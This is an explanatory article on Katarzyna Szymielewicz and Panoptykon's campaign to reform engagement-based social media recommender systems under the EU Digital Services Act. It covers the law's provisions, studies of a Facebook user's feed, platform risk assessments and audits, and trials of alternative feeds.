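# Katarzyna Szymielewicz on fixing recommender systems under the EU's Digital Services Act

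## What did Szymielewicz want from the Digital Services Act, and what did the law provide?

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and activist who co-founded and leads the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw non-profit that since 2009 has monitored how states and companies use personal data. Since 2021 she and Panoptykon have campaigned to change social media feeds through the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. The campaign concerns recommender systems, the algorithms that select and rank the content each user sees. Szymielewicz considers such filters necessary, and wrote in *Grantee Spotlight*, a piece for the funder Civitates, that without them "we would be entirely lost on the internet". But she objects that the dominant platforms built theirs to keep people clicking and scrolling for as long as possible.

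Szymielewicz came to the subject through data protection. She worked in that field at the law firm Clifford Chance from 2005 to 2009, according to her Privacy Conference 2018 speaker profile, *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, and later served as vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a coalition of privacy and civil rights groups. In 2019, according to her 2026 account in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, she published a manifesto on the internet's "broken data ecosystem" and called for users to regain control of their experience online. The DSA campaign extended that idea from data to feeds. Her colleagues at Panoptykon, chiefly the lawyer Karolina Iwańska, wrote its 2021 articles, and the central document of that year was a letter from dozens of organisations.

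### How an engagement-based feed works

A large platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so it chooses in stages. Software first gathers candidates: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has watched before. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. It bases the estimates largely on the user's past behaviour, which makes this a form of profiling (the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests, traits or behaviour). The system combines the estimates into one number:

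score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

It then sorts the candidates by score and applies final filters, for instance to remove posts that break the rules or stop one account from filling the screen.

The weights can change which post ranks higher even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40. An angry post about politics has chances of 5%, 4% and 1%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.95. The angry post ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. If the platform sets all three weights to 1, the photo scores 0.115 and the angry post 0.10, so the photo ranks higher. Unless the company adds a term for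 it, nothing in the sum measures whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad to have seen it.

Panoptykon Foundation's *Can the EU Digital Services Act contest the power of Big Tech* (2021), written by Iwańska, gives a commercial explanation for why companies choose weights that favour reactions. Platforms funded by targeted advertising want to show as many adverts as people will tolerate without leaving. When people spend more time on a platform, they see more adverts and provide more behavioural data for targeting later ones. According to Panoptykon's open letter of 2021, advertising that year brought in more than 80% of the revenue of Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and nearly 98% of Facebook's. The argument explains the companies' incentive but does not show how much harm that incentive causes.

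### The open letter of September 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the DSA in December 2020. The proposal required the largest platforms to include an option without profiling in their feed settings. Panoptykon still called it a missed opportunity, because it didn't limit profiling itself and left platforms free to use manipulative design to steer users away from that option. The proposal then went to the European Parliament, where the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) took the lead. Its members tabled over 2,200 amendments. Panoptykon had drafted and lobbied for some amendments of its own, and was pleased with what the members tabled.

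On 22 September 2021 Panoptykon Foundation (2021) and its allies wrote to the committee with six demands:

1. Platforms should disclose to users all key information about their algorithms, including the goals for which they optimise them.
2. Civil society organisations and journalists should have access to the data they need to monitor those algorithms.
3. Independent auditors should check the platforms' own risk assessments.
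4. Users should have protection by default against intrusive use of their data and against deceptive interfaces.
5. Users should have more control over how recommender systems operate.
6. Users should be able to choose a third-party recommender system, a ranking service run by an independent provider in place of the platform's own.

Panoptykon Foundation's *Big Tech platforms are hurting us* (2021) announced the letter as the work of 50 organisations, but the letter lists 34 signatories. One of them, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), signed on behalf of 18 member organisations, including the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which also signed separately. Counting EPD's members instead of EPD itself, and ARTICLE 19 only once, gives 50. The figure is therefore defensible, but EPD's members may have had little to do with the text.

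Three of the demands would have changed the feed itself. The most immediate was that platforms should use no personal data by default, for either recommendations or advertising, so that anyone who wanted a personalised feed would have to ask for it. The signatories wanted this because a platform can predict a user's sexuality, religion or anxieties from clicks, even if the user has never disclosed them. Iwańska had argued in August that a ban on sensitive categories would not prevent such predictions, because a learning algorithm finds substitutes. Hours spent online can stand in for age or employment, and a set of liked pages for political opinion. Panoptykon therefore went further than the letter and wanted a total ban on inferences in ranking and advertising, with personalisation based only on information that users deliberately supply.

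Under the Commission's draft, a platform could offer its existing algorithm on an all-or-nothing basis, and the only guaranteed alternative was an option without profiling. The signatories wanted the law to require platforms to let users modify the algorithm's goals and parameters. In the example above, a user could have reduced the weight on comments or asked for a different objective. The signatories did not specify which goals or how many controls platforms would have to offer, so legislators would have had to decide both.

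Letting users choose third-party recommender systems was the most ambitious idea, since it would have separated hosting posts from deciding who sees them, which platforms now do together. Facebook would still store the content, but a newspaper, a charity or a start-up could rank it for any user who preferred their service. The signatories compared this to telecommunications, where rival companies compete over the same infrastructure. The idea depends on interoperability, meaning technical and legal arrangements that let outside services connect to a platform's content and social connections. ARTICLE 19's *Digital Services Act* (2021) had already drafted the idea as legal text that May. Under its draft, platforms would have had to give outside providers fair and non-discriminatory access to the features their own recommender systems use, along with performance and engagement metrics. Platforms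 could have restricted that access only temporarily, for technical problems, and with notice within 24 hours.

The letter barely addressed the difficulties of using outside recommender systems. *Designing standardized pluggable recommender systems*, a paper sympathetic to the idea, lists three: an outside ranker must fetch large volumes of data quickly, it may receive personal data that users would not want it to have, and it may cut the platform off from the advertising that pays for hosting. The signatories addressed privacy in a footnote, which said that outside providers would have to comply with EU data protection law, but they did not say how hosting would be paid for.

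### What Parliament and the governments did with the demands

That autumn Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of the company's internal documents. Access Now, ARTICLE 19, EPD and Panoptykon responded with a further appeal in the EPD's *Joint Statement on Recommender Systems*. They argued that Facebook knew its engagement-based ranking was causing harm, and urged members of Parliament to "democratise" recommender systems through the DSA.

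The third-party amendment still failed. IMCO voted on 14 December 2021, and the Greens/EFA's *DSA*, an article-by-article account by the Green group in Parliament, records that the liberal Renew group and the centre-right European People's Party rejected the Greens' proposals for interoperable recommender systems. The Greens were on the losing side and do not give their opponents' reasons. The full Parliament adopted its position on 20 January 2022 by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt Christel Schaldemose's report on 'DSA' proposal*. The text contained no right to an outside ranking service. In EDRi's *European Parliament approves rights-respecting DSA*, Iwańska regretted that Parliament had refused to let people choose "trusted alternatives to toxic, engagement-based algorithms". Parliament also did not make the non-profiling option the default,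 although committee members had tabled amendments to do so.

Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents the national governments, and the result became law in October 2022. The law includes none of the three demands that would have changed the feed itself. It includes some of the letter's other demands, but not everything Parliament had accepted.

For example, the European Parliament (2022) had voted to make platforms disclose "what objectives the relevant system has been optimised for" and explain what role users' behaviour plays in the results. Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains neither duty. It requires platforms to set out in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A company can therefore tell users that "posts you are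 likely to interact with" come first without saying that it is maximising time spent. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change the parameters and, where several options exist, let users switch between them directly from where the ranked content appears, but the article does not oblige platforms to create such options.

Article 27 did end up covering more platforms than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had proposed these duties only for very large online platforms (VLOPs), those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that it has designated for the strictest rules. The final version extends them to smaller online platforms. In May 2023 Panoptykon Foundation (2023) found that the official Polish translation had kept the narrower scope, and warned that companies with millions of users in Poland might wrongly conclude that the article did not apply to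 them.

The campaigners got about half of what they asked for on data access. Parliament had voted to let vetted non-profit bodies, as well as academics, request internal platform data. Article 40 reserves that route for vetted researchers affiliated to a research organisation, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study systemic risks, the broad harms that very large platforms must assess. Researchers at non-profits may also use data that is already publicly accessible on the platform. Journalists get no route of their own. Parliament had also deleted a reference to trade secrets from the grounds on which a platform can object to a request, which the Greens celebrated as a big success, but the final text restored it. A platform that objects must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the national regulator decides.

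The demand for audits came closest to being fully met, though the Commission's draft had already included them. Under Article 37, every VLOP must pay for an independent audit of its risk assessment and other duties at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. If the audit opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. The signatories had also wanted auditors to be public bodies or have a regulator's approval, but Article 37 does not require this.

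The last demand, protection by default, was only partly met. Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. The ban does not apply to practices that EU data protection law or the directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so it excludes many of the misleading consent screens the campaigners had in mind. Separate provisions prohibit adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, and adverts based on profiling of children. These provisions apply only to advertising, so a platform may still use a profile to decide which posts to show.

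### The duties that remained, and the gap in Article 38

With the direct remedies gone, the most useful part of the Act for Szymielewicz is its risk management system. Article 34 requires VLOPs to assess the systemic risks from their services at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic discourse, public security, public health, gender-based violence, the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

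Because Article 35 uses the word "may", a platform must reduce its risks but can choose, in the first instance, how to do so. One company might alter its ranking, another might hire moderators or run an awareness campaign, and each could argue that it has complied. The Commission, which enforces the duties specific to VLOPs, has to show otherwise. It can open investigations, impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover and order interim measures in urgent cases. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller platforms. On request, VLOPs must explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to the Commission or the national coordinator, so regulators can get information that Article 27 does not entitle users to. The Greens had wanted an independent EU agency in the Commission's place because they thought a body under political leadership would face heavy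 lobbying.

Only Article 38 gives users a right to a different feed. It requires VLOPs to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Amazon challenged its designation as a VLOP in court and asked, if the designation stood, to be released from the Article 38 duty. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the duties on VLOPs can be costly and technically complex, and that they interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, but dismissed the action.

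Article 38 does not require platforms to make the non-profiling feed the default, so they can start new users on the profiled feed and offer the alternative as a setting. It also sets no quality standard for the alternative, so a bare list of the newest posts will do. Szymielewicz reports that VLOPs do not make their non-profiling feeds the default and that few people choose them. Her later advocacy tries to close this gap through enforcement. She argues, in effect, that if profiling by default contributes to a systemic risk, Article 35 already gives the Commission grounds to demand something safer. A platform could reply that legislators were presented with a rule turning profiling off by default in 2021 and did not adopt it. Their decision not to impose the rule on every VLOP does not settle what a particular platform must do once its own risks are known, but it does mean that the Commission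 would need evidence about that platform's feed.

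## How do recommender systems create risks, and what should an audit examine?

Outsiders can't easily collect evidence about a platform's feed because the company holds the data. Panoptykon got round this by recording what Facebook showed to one person, first adverts in 2021 and then suggested posts in 2023. Piotr Sapieżyński, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, worked with Panoptykon both times.

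### Two studies of one user's feed

The user, whom Panoptykon called Joanna, was the mother of a toddler and had lost a parent to cancer. She complained that Facebook kept showing her adverts about illness. Iwańska and a colleague, Anna Obem, report in EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) that the team analysed more than 2,000 adverts from Joanna's feed over two months. About one in five concerned health, and many of those featured terminally ill children or fertility problems. Facebook had also assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder", which it had probably inferred from her activity on and off the platform. Joanna used EU data protection law to ask Facebook how it had assigned them, but had received no meaningful answer when the article appeared.

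She then disabled the health-related interests in her settings. Adverts aimed at those interests disappeared, but Facebook inferred new interests, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". The adverts that troubled her most, about prenatal and infant health, were as common as before. When she asked for fewer adverts about parenting, their number fell and then rose again. After two months, she was seeing almost as many disturbing adverts as at the start. According to Panoptykon, this happened because advertisers choose an audience, but Facebook decides which members see each advert. Disabling an interest limits the advertiser's choice but leaves Facebook's own profile of the user in place.

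Panoptykon's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) describes the later study, which covered posts that Facebook labelled "suggested for you". Joanna's feed contained over 2,500 of them in just under two months in June and July 2023. Of these, 1,416 (about 56%, or 27 a day) were on topics she found distressing, such as the sudden deaths of young people or trivial symptoms that turned out to be cancer. For a week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. She then stopped and waited, but the posts did not become less frequent. Meta, Facebook's parent company, tells users in *User Control* that hiding a post "will train our systems to deliver fewer posts like it".

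According to Sapieżyński, the clicks had shown Facebook that she was not interested, but her activity history still resembled that of people who engage with such posts. The system treats engagement as a sign that a user wants more, so it kept showing her those posts. Panoptykon added that clicking to hide a post is itself a form of engagement. Both accounts are plausible, but the study could not test them because nobody outside Facebook could see how its software used the clicks.

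With one participant and no control account, the researchers also could not tell whether the clicks had slowed an increase that would otherwise have occurred, or how much of the 56% was due to Joanna's profile and how much to the general popularity of alarming health stories on Polish Facebook. Both studies predate 25 August 2023, when the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, so neither is evidence of a breach. Commenting on the results, Szymielewicz made the narrower point that the law does not oblige platforms to offer such buttons, but the buttons should work if they do. In a much larger study, the non-profit Mozilla recruited nearly 23,000 people to test YouTube's controls and found them largely ineffective, as Fortune (2022) reported. That makes Joanna's experience look less like a fluke, although Mozilla tested a different company's software.

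### Six hypotheses about harm

In August 2023, as platforms prepared their first risk assessments, Szymielewicz and Panoptykon's Dorota Głowacka drafted *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a briefing to help the Commission review those assessments. Szymielewicz was then also a senior adviser at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The briefing contains six hypotheses about how recommender systems contribute to systemic risks, each with evidence and questions for platforms. The campaign network People vs Big Tech published a summary.

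One risk is that platforms amplify borderline content, posts that come close to breaking the rules without doing so. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it gets to the line, wherever the company draws it. A system that ranks by engagement will push such posts up unless the company adds a penalty. Szymielewicz and Głowacka cite Mozilla's finding that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers reported as harmful. The figure means little unless we know what share of all viewing came from recommendations. A more useful result from the same research is that recommended videos were 40% more likely to be reported than videos people had searched for, though people may also be more forgiving of videos they chose themselves. Szymielewicz and Głowacka wanted platforms to disclose what proportion of recommended content their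 own systems had flagged as borderline.

Ranking may also reward the users who provoke the strongest reactions. If angry replies raise a post's score as much as friendly ones, provocative users gain reach and other people have a reason to imitate them. European political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking formula had forced them to use far more negative content than before. The briefing also cites a study of American pages and groups on Facebook, in which 1% of accounts produced 35% of all interactions. This does not show that ranking caused the concentration, because a small minority produces most of the activity in many forums. The authors asked whether platforms distinguish positive from negative engagement, such as forwarding a post approvingly and adding a hostile comment.

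Platforms sometimes restrict reach deliberately. Journalists at netzpolitik.org and The Intercept obtained documents in which TikTok told moderators to limit the audience of videos by disabled, overweight and LGBT+ users, partly on the grounds that such videos might attract bullying. The company's own instructions are firmer evidence than an outside count of who appears in feeds. Szymielewicz and Głowacka wanted to know which features make a person or post "non-recommendable", and whether the platform's terms and conditions disclose them.

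Joanna's case illustrates the hypothesis that platforms exploit personal data in ways that harm health. The system recommends more of whatever held the user's attention, even when an eating disorder or anxiety drives that attention, and each response strengthens the prediction. Moderators will not catch the problem, because every post may be harmless on its own. The Wall Street Journal tested how attention shapes recommendations with more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. When some of them lingered on weight-loss and exercise videos, those topics soon filled more than half of their feeds. The experiment shows that attention alone can narrow a feed, although few people scroll as consistently as a programmed account. The relevant question put to platforms was how "show me less" settings change the mix of suggested content.

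The hypothesis on addictive design extends beyond ranking to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Most of the evidence links heavy use to poor sleep or depression, but these correlations do not show which causes the other. An experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues is more informative. People who gave up social media for a time, or who could set limits on their future use, used it less afterwards, which suggests that habit plays a part. Platforms could use their own records to answer the briefing's question about how engagement changes when users turn notifications off.

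The claim that personalisation leads to discrimination has the best experimental support, which comes from advertising. In a 2019 study that Sapieżyński co-authored, researchers ran job adverts on Facebook at the same time, with the same bidding strategy and the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The researchers had not chosen either skew, so Facebook's delivery system must have introduced it. The briefing accordingly contains a question about how platforms prevent their categories from acting as proxies for sensitive characteristics.

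Szymielewicz and Głowacka acknowledged that researchers lacked the data to verify most of these causal claims. Outside audits had led to disputes about whether the harms came from design or from "natural patterns in human behaviour". For example, someone who fears cancer may seek out stories about it on any website. Szymielewicz and Głowacka hoped that the risk assessments, and the audits and investigations that followed, would settle these disputes.

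### What an auditor would need to see

The second part of the briefing lists what platforms should disclose to regulators, auditors and independent researchers. It starts with a chart of the system's architecture, from gathering candidate posts to applying the final filters. For each component, the platform would list the inputs, such as viewing history or time of day, and how much each one influences the output. It would also disclose the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, since this shows what a model has learned to predict. Finally, it would disclose the training data, who labelled it, how often the platform retrains the model and how it measures performance once the system is running.

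Platforms would also report the results of emergency interventions. Before the 2020 US presidential election, for example, Facebook made 63 temporary changes, including demoting posts likely to contain hate speech. Szymielewicz wrote in 2026 that outsiders still knew very little about what the company had changed or what effect the changes had.

An auditor could use these disclosures to test the hypothesis about health by examining how the system handles clicks like Joanna's. The architecture chart would show whether a click on "I don't want to see this" reaches the software that gathers candidate posts. If it affects only the later scoring, the software will keep gathering new stories about illness. The description of inputs would show whether the click counts against one post, its publisher or the whole topic. If the training data contained few such clicks, the model might also be bad at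 predicting them.

The weights would show whether a user's click to hide a post can change the ranking. Suppose a cancer story gets 0.60 points for predicted engagement and a recipe gets 0.30. The model estimates a 10% chance that the user will hide the cancer story and no chance that she will hide the recipe. If the platform multiplies that chance by 2 and subtracts the result, the cancer story scores 0.40 and still ranks first. With a multiplier of 5, it scores 0.10 and drops below the recipe.

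Such documents would explain how a feed could keep showing posts about illness, but an auditor would need an experiment to measure how far the design is responsible. The platform could randomly divide users who have hidden health posts into two groups and use a higher multiplier for one. Since the groups would have similar habits on average, any consistent difference in what they saw, or in how they said they felt, would come from the change in ranking. Platforms routinely run such experiments, known as A/B tests. Szymielewicz and Głowacka asked platforms to describe any tests that aimed to reduce harm to mental health, including the alternative designs and the measures of success.

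### What platforms and auditors have published

The risk assessments that platforms have published contain very little of this. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) reviewed reports from Google, Meta, TikTok and X. It found that the companies concentrated on what users post and neglected the design of their own services, and that most of the data in the reports was already public. The Coordination Group worked on the analysis with the Recommender Systems Task Force, an informal group of researchers and campaigners that Szymielewicz had proposed in 2022.

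Meta and Google were partial exceptions. Meta wrote that it limits the role of shares and comments in distributing sensitive topics, which in effect accepts that the choice of signals affects risk. Google considered whether YouTube might stimulate behavioural addiction in children, and listed reminders to take a break among its remedies. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) pointed out that Google did not show whether YouTube's time-management tools reduce that risk.

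The companies said they withheld detail because the data could expose trade secrets or help bad actors, and because the DSA does not explicitly require them to publish it. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group proposed a compromise on ranking weights in which auditors would receive the exact numbers and the public would learn only which quarter of the range each weight falls into. The DSA lets platforms remove confidential material from the public version of a report if they send the full version to the regulators, so the Commission may know more than the reviewers did.

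The companies' later reports were tidier but not much more informative. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), examined three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It concluded that the companies shared no information about any algorithms except those used for content moderation, which is probably too sweeping, and that none of them had addressed Panoptykon's research on Facebook. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and EPD, reviewed the reports published in November 2025 and credited TikTok with a clearer description of its recommender system. It still found no baseline figures, amplification rates or comparison with alternative measures, and called recommender systems the "least assessable structural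 component of systemic risk".

These reviewers are not neutral, since EPD signed the 2021 letter and ECNL belongs to EDRi, as Panoptykon does. But anyone can check whether a published report contains a given figure. KGI also identified much the same gaps in the first round, both in coverage of platform design's role and in data, metrics and methods.

According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, auditors can demand access to IT systems, testing environments, staff and personal data, and only the Commission has comparable powers. They appear to have made limited use of this access. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found the auditors reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially around recommender systems. Three accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. DSA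 Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* traces their approach to the norms of financial and sustainability auditing.

The auditors also had no agreed standard to apply. KGI's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* documents inconsistencies in how platforms and auditors defined key terms and assessed the performance of recommender systems, which makes one auditor's opinion hard to compare with another's. The first joint report on systemic risks by the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, did not provide a standard either. As Liberties and EPD complained, it lists the measures platforms use without judging whether they are adequate.

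Researchers' access to internal data under Article 40 had made little visible difference by early 2026. The Commission's detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only in October 2025. In February 2026 Szymielewicz described both the audits and the access scheme as "in their infancy", and could not yet say how good the data researchers obtained would be. A month later ECNL reported that platforms make access to data difficult or refuse it, and that few civil society organisations have the expertise to analyse internal data. Neither cited any finding about recommender systems from an Article 40 request. EU regulators expect future editions of their annual risk report to draw on such research, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. ECNL argues that data access will not make up for weak risk assessments, and that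 platforms should publish the evidence for their claims without waiting for researchers' requests.

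## What kind of feed should replace one built on engagement?

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, so their users can already leave the engagement-based one. In February 2026, Szymielewicz judged the alternatives poor because they either list posts chronologically or show whatever is trending, and so tend to be irrelevant to the user or very low in quality. Few people try them, and many who do switch back. Citing KGI, she added that most of these feeds are hard to reach, and that companies can then present low take-up as proof that users prefer engagement-based ranking.

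### The alternatives on offer

Fabbri (2026) found much the same in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, which compares the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with the settings in their apps. On Instagram, a user who turns personalisation off gets posts in reverse chronological order. YouTube has no single switch, so the user has to turn off or delete watch history, search history and Google account activity one by one. EY still passed both platforms on Article 38. KPMG gave TikTok a negative result, but only because its Stories feature had lacked a non-personalised option for part of the audit period.

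A review of documents and menus can't show why people switch back, and the platforms may do some of the switching themselves. Fabbri recounts that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court, complaining that Facebook and Instagram put users back on the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Ease of access may matter too. X keeps its chronological feed in its own tab, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that 24% of the American users they recruited in 2023 were already using it, a sizeable minority for a feed that isn't the default.

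Fabbri also found that Instagram disclosed 442 signals that feed its recommender systems and 55 ways for users to influence them, while TikTok disclosed 170 signals and 22 controls. Most of Instagram's controls are familiar buttons such as save, mute, hide and report. They let people react to a post but rarely let them say what they would rather see.

### From extra controls to a different default

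Szymielewicz proposes what she calls authentic personalisation, a feed that users shape through deliberate choices. In November 2023, a group of researchers, campaigners, technologists and designers made an early attempt to design one in People vs. Big Tech's *Prototyping User Empowerment*. They proposed nine changes to platforms' interfaces, including new ways to give feedback on content, controls over the signals that determine the feed, and features to protect wellbeing. These were a starting point for research with users, and the group wanted platforms to test them openly and the Commission to use its guidelines and other powers to make platforms adopt the best ones. But controls help only the people who use them, so a platform could add many and leave everyone else on the old feed.

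Szymielewicz turned to the default feed in *Safe by Default*, a People vs. Big Tech briefing she drafted with input from Głowacka and three experts outside Panoptykon. The network released it on 7 March 2024 with a letter from over a dozen organisations (People vs. Big Tech, *Civil Society Groups Demand Social Media Platforms Go "Safe By Default"*, 2024). The organisations wanted the Commission to act in time for that year's European elections. The briefing sets out five changes.

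Profiling would be off by default, so platforms would stop tracking people's behavior to infer their interests. The default feed would use only the interests users declare when they set up a profile and explicit feedback, such as a click on "show me less".

Suppose a platform predicts engagement of 0.80 for an alarming health story and 0.30 for a local news story, so a feed ranked by engagement puts the health story first. But the user has asked for less about health, which counts as −1, and has said she is interested in local news, which counts as +1. If the platform ranks by this explicit feedback, the local news story comes first, no matter how likely she is to click on the health story.

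Most posts would score zero under this rule, because nobody declares a view on everything. Someone who has named three interests and clicked two buttons gives the software very little information for ordering thousands of posts, so it needs another rule to break ties. Using recency would push the feed back towards a chronological list, while using popularity would push it towards whatever is trending. Szymielewicz finds both designs inadequate.

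**Other ranking signals.** Under the second change, platforms would prioritize not only explicit feedback but also signs that a source is credible and "bridging" signals, which show that a post appeals to people who differ from one another. Suppose a post mocking the government gets 90 approvals from opposition supporters and 10 from government supporters, while a post about hospital waiting times gets 40 from each group. The mocking post leads by 100 to 80 in total approvals. A simple bridging rule might instead score each post by its approvals from the group that liked it less, which would put the hospital post ahead by 40 to 10.

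To apply such a rule, the platform has to know which camp each user belongs to. It would normally infer that from behaviour, which is what turning profiling off by default is meant to prevent. It could instead ask users, or have software assess the text of the post rather than its readers.

**Conscious choice.** Users would get sliders for different goals (more long or short pieces, more local or global news), a "hard stop" button to remove a category of content, and a button to reset the feed. Platforms would also prompt users to declare their interests and show them how their choices change the feed. Szymielewicz also listed third-party recommender systems as a possibility.

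The industry has since moved some way in this direction. In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which uses AI to list the topics a person's Reels feed favours and lets them edit the list, The National (2026) reported. TikTok has topic sliders and a reset, and YouTube has experimented with a box in which users type what they want more or less of, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. These tools resemble the ones in *Safe by Default*, but Instagram's users edit a list based on the platform's existing profile of them. An older YouTube feature that Fabbri examined has a similar starting point, since people pick topics from a menu that YouTube compiles from their existing recommendations.

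Platforms would add friction to slow people down, with "think before you share" messages, limits on resharing, and nudges to log off. These measures are meant to interrupt habits, so they would work alongside any method of ranking.

Szymielewicz wanted platforms to stop using addictive features altogether. Her list includes infinite scroll, video autoplay, notifications that are on by default, and buttons that give a false sense of control, like the one that failed Joanna.

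Szymielewicz acknowledged that changes to such complex systems can cause new harms. She therefore proposed that platforms first test and refine the measures, with guidance from the Commission and its technical unit, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.

### Would the proposed default still count as profiling?

*Safe by Default* rules out behavioural profiling, but the DSA doesn't distinguish it from other profiling. Cooper and Chapman point out in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* that Article 38 uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to analyse or predict their preferences and interests. This includes personal data that people volunteer, such as a declared interest in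 local news.

A platform that shows posts labelled "local news" to a user who asked for them could argue that it is only carrying out an instruction and evaluates nobody. That seems right for a simple filter. The argument is harder to defend once software combines several declared interests and a history of clicks on "show me less" to estimate which of two posts the user would prefer. Even one such click requires the platform to predict the user's preferences, because it must decide how widely to apply the click.

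Szymielewicz's preferred default feed might therefore not qualify as the non-profiling feed that Article 38 requires. This makes the slogan awkward, but the proposal can still work. She presents the changes as ways to reduce systemic risks, and Article 35 doesn't limit platforms to measures that avoid profiling. A company could make the declared-interest feed its default and offer an unpersonalised one as the Article 38 option. Regulators can also distinguish behaviour from stated wishes without relying on the GDPR's definition of profiling, as the EU's guidelines on protecting minors already do. KGI calls those guidelines the first regulatory framework to make this distinction.

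### What trials of other feeds have found

The large field trials of recent years did not test a feed built on declared interests. They compared engagement-based feeds with chronological ones, or with feeds that researchers had re-ranked based on the posts' content.

Early results gave reformers little encouragement. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change, according to results published in 2023. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not detectably change attitudes either.

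Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off might come too late to undo its effects, so they tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ). It also shifted their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, and made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Political attitudes did not change among people who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed.

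The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. But the users who started on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it over the default, so they may differ from everyone else. If the explanation is right, a safer default would help new accounts most. Existing users would still have a list of followed accounts that the old feed had helped to build, and a reset button that cleared only the platform's predictions would not change that list.

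Neither switch on X changed affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. Re-ranking did reduce it in a ten-day experiment on X that Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then reported a larger and longer test. A browser extension altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Each participant kept the normal feed or received one of five alternatives.

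| Feed | What the extension did | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not statistically significant |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not statistically significant |
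| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not statistically significant |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five feeds, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has grown in two and a half years of the long-term American trend. Part of this came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. The effect is small, and a result at the 5% significance level deserves some caution when a study has ten main outcomes, but Piccardi's similar result makes it more believable.

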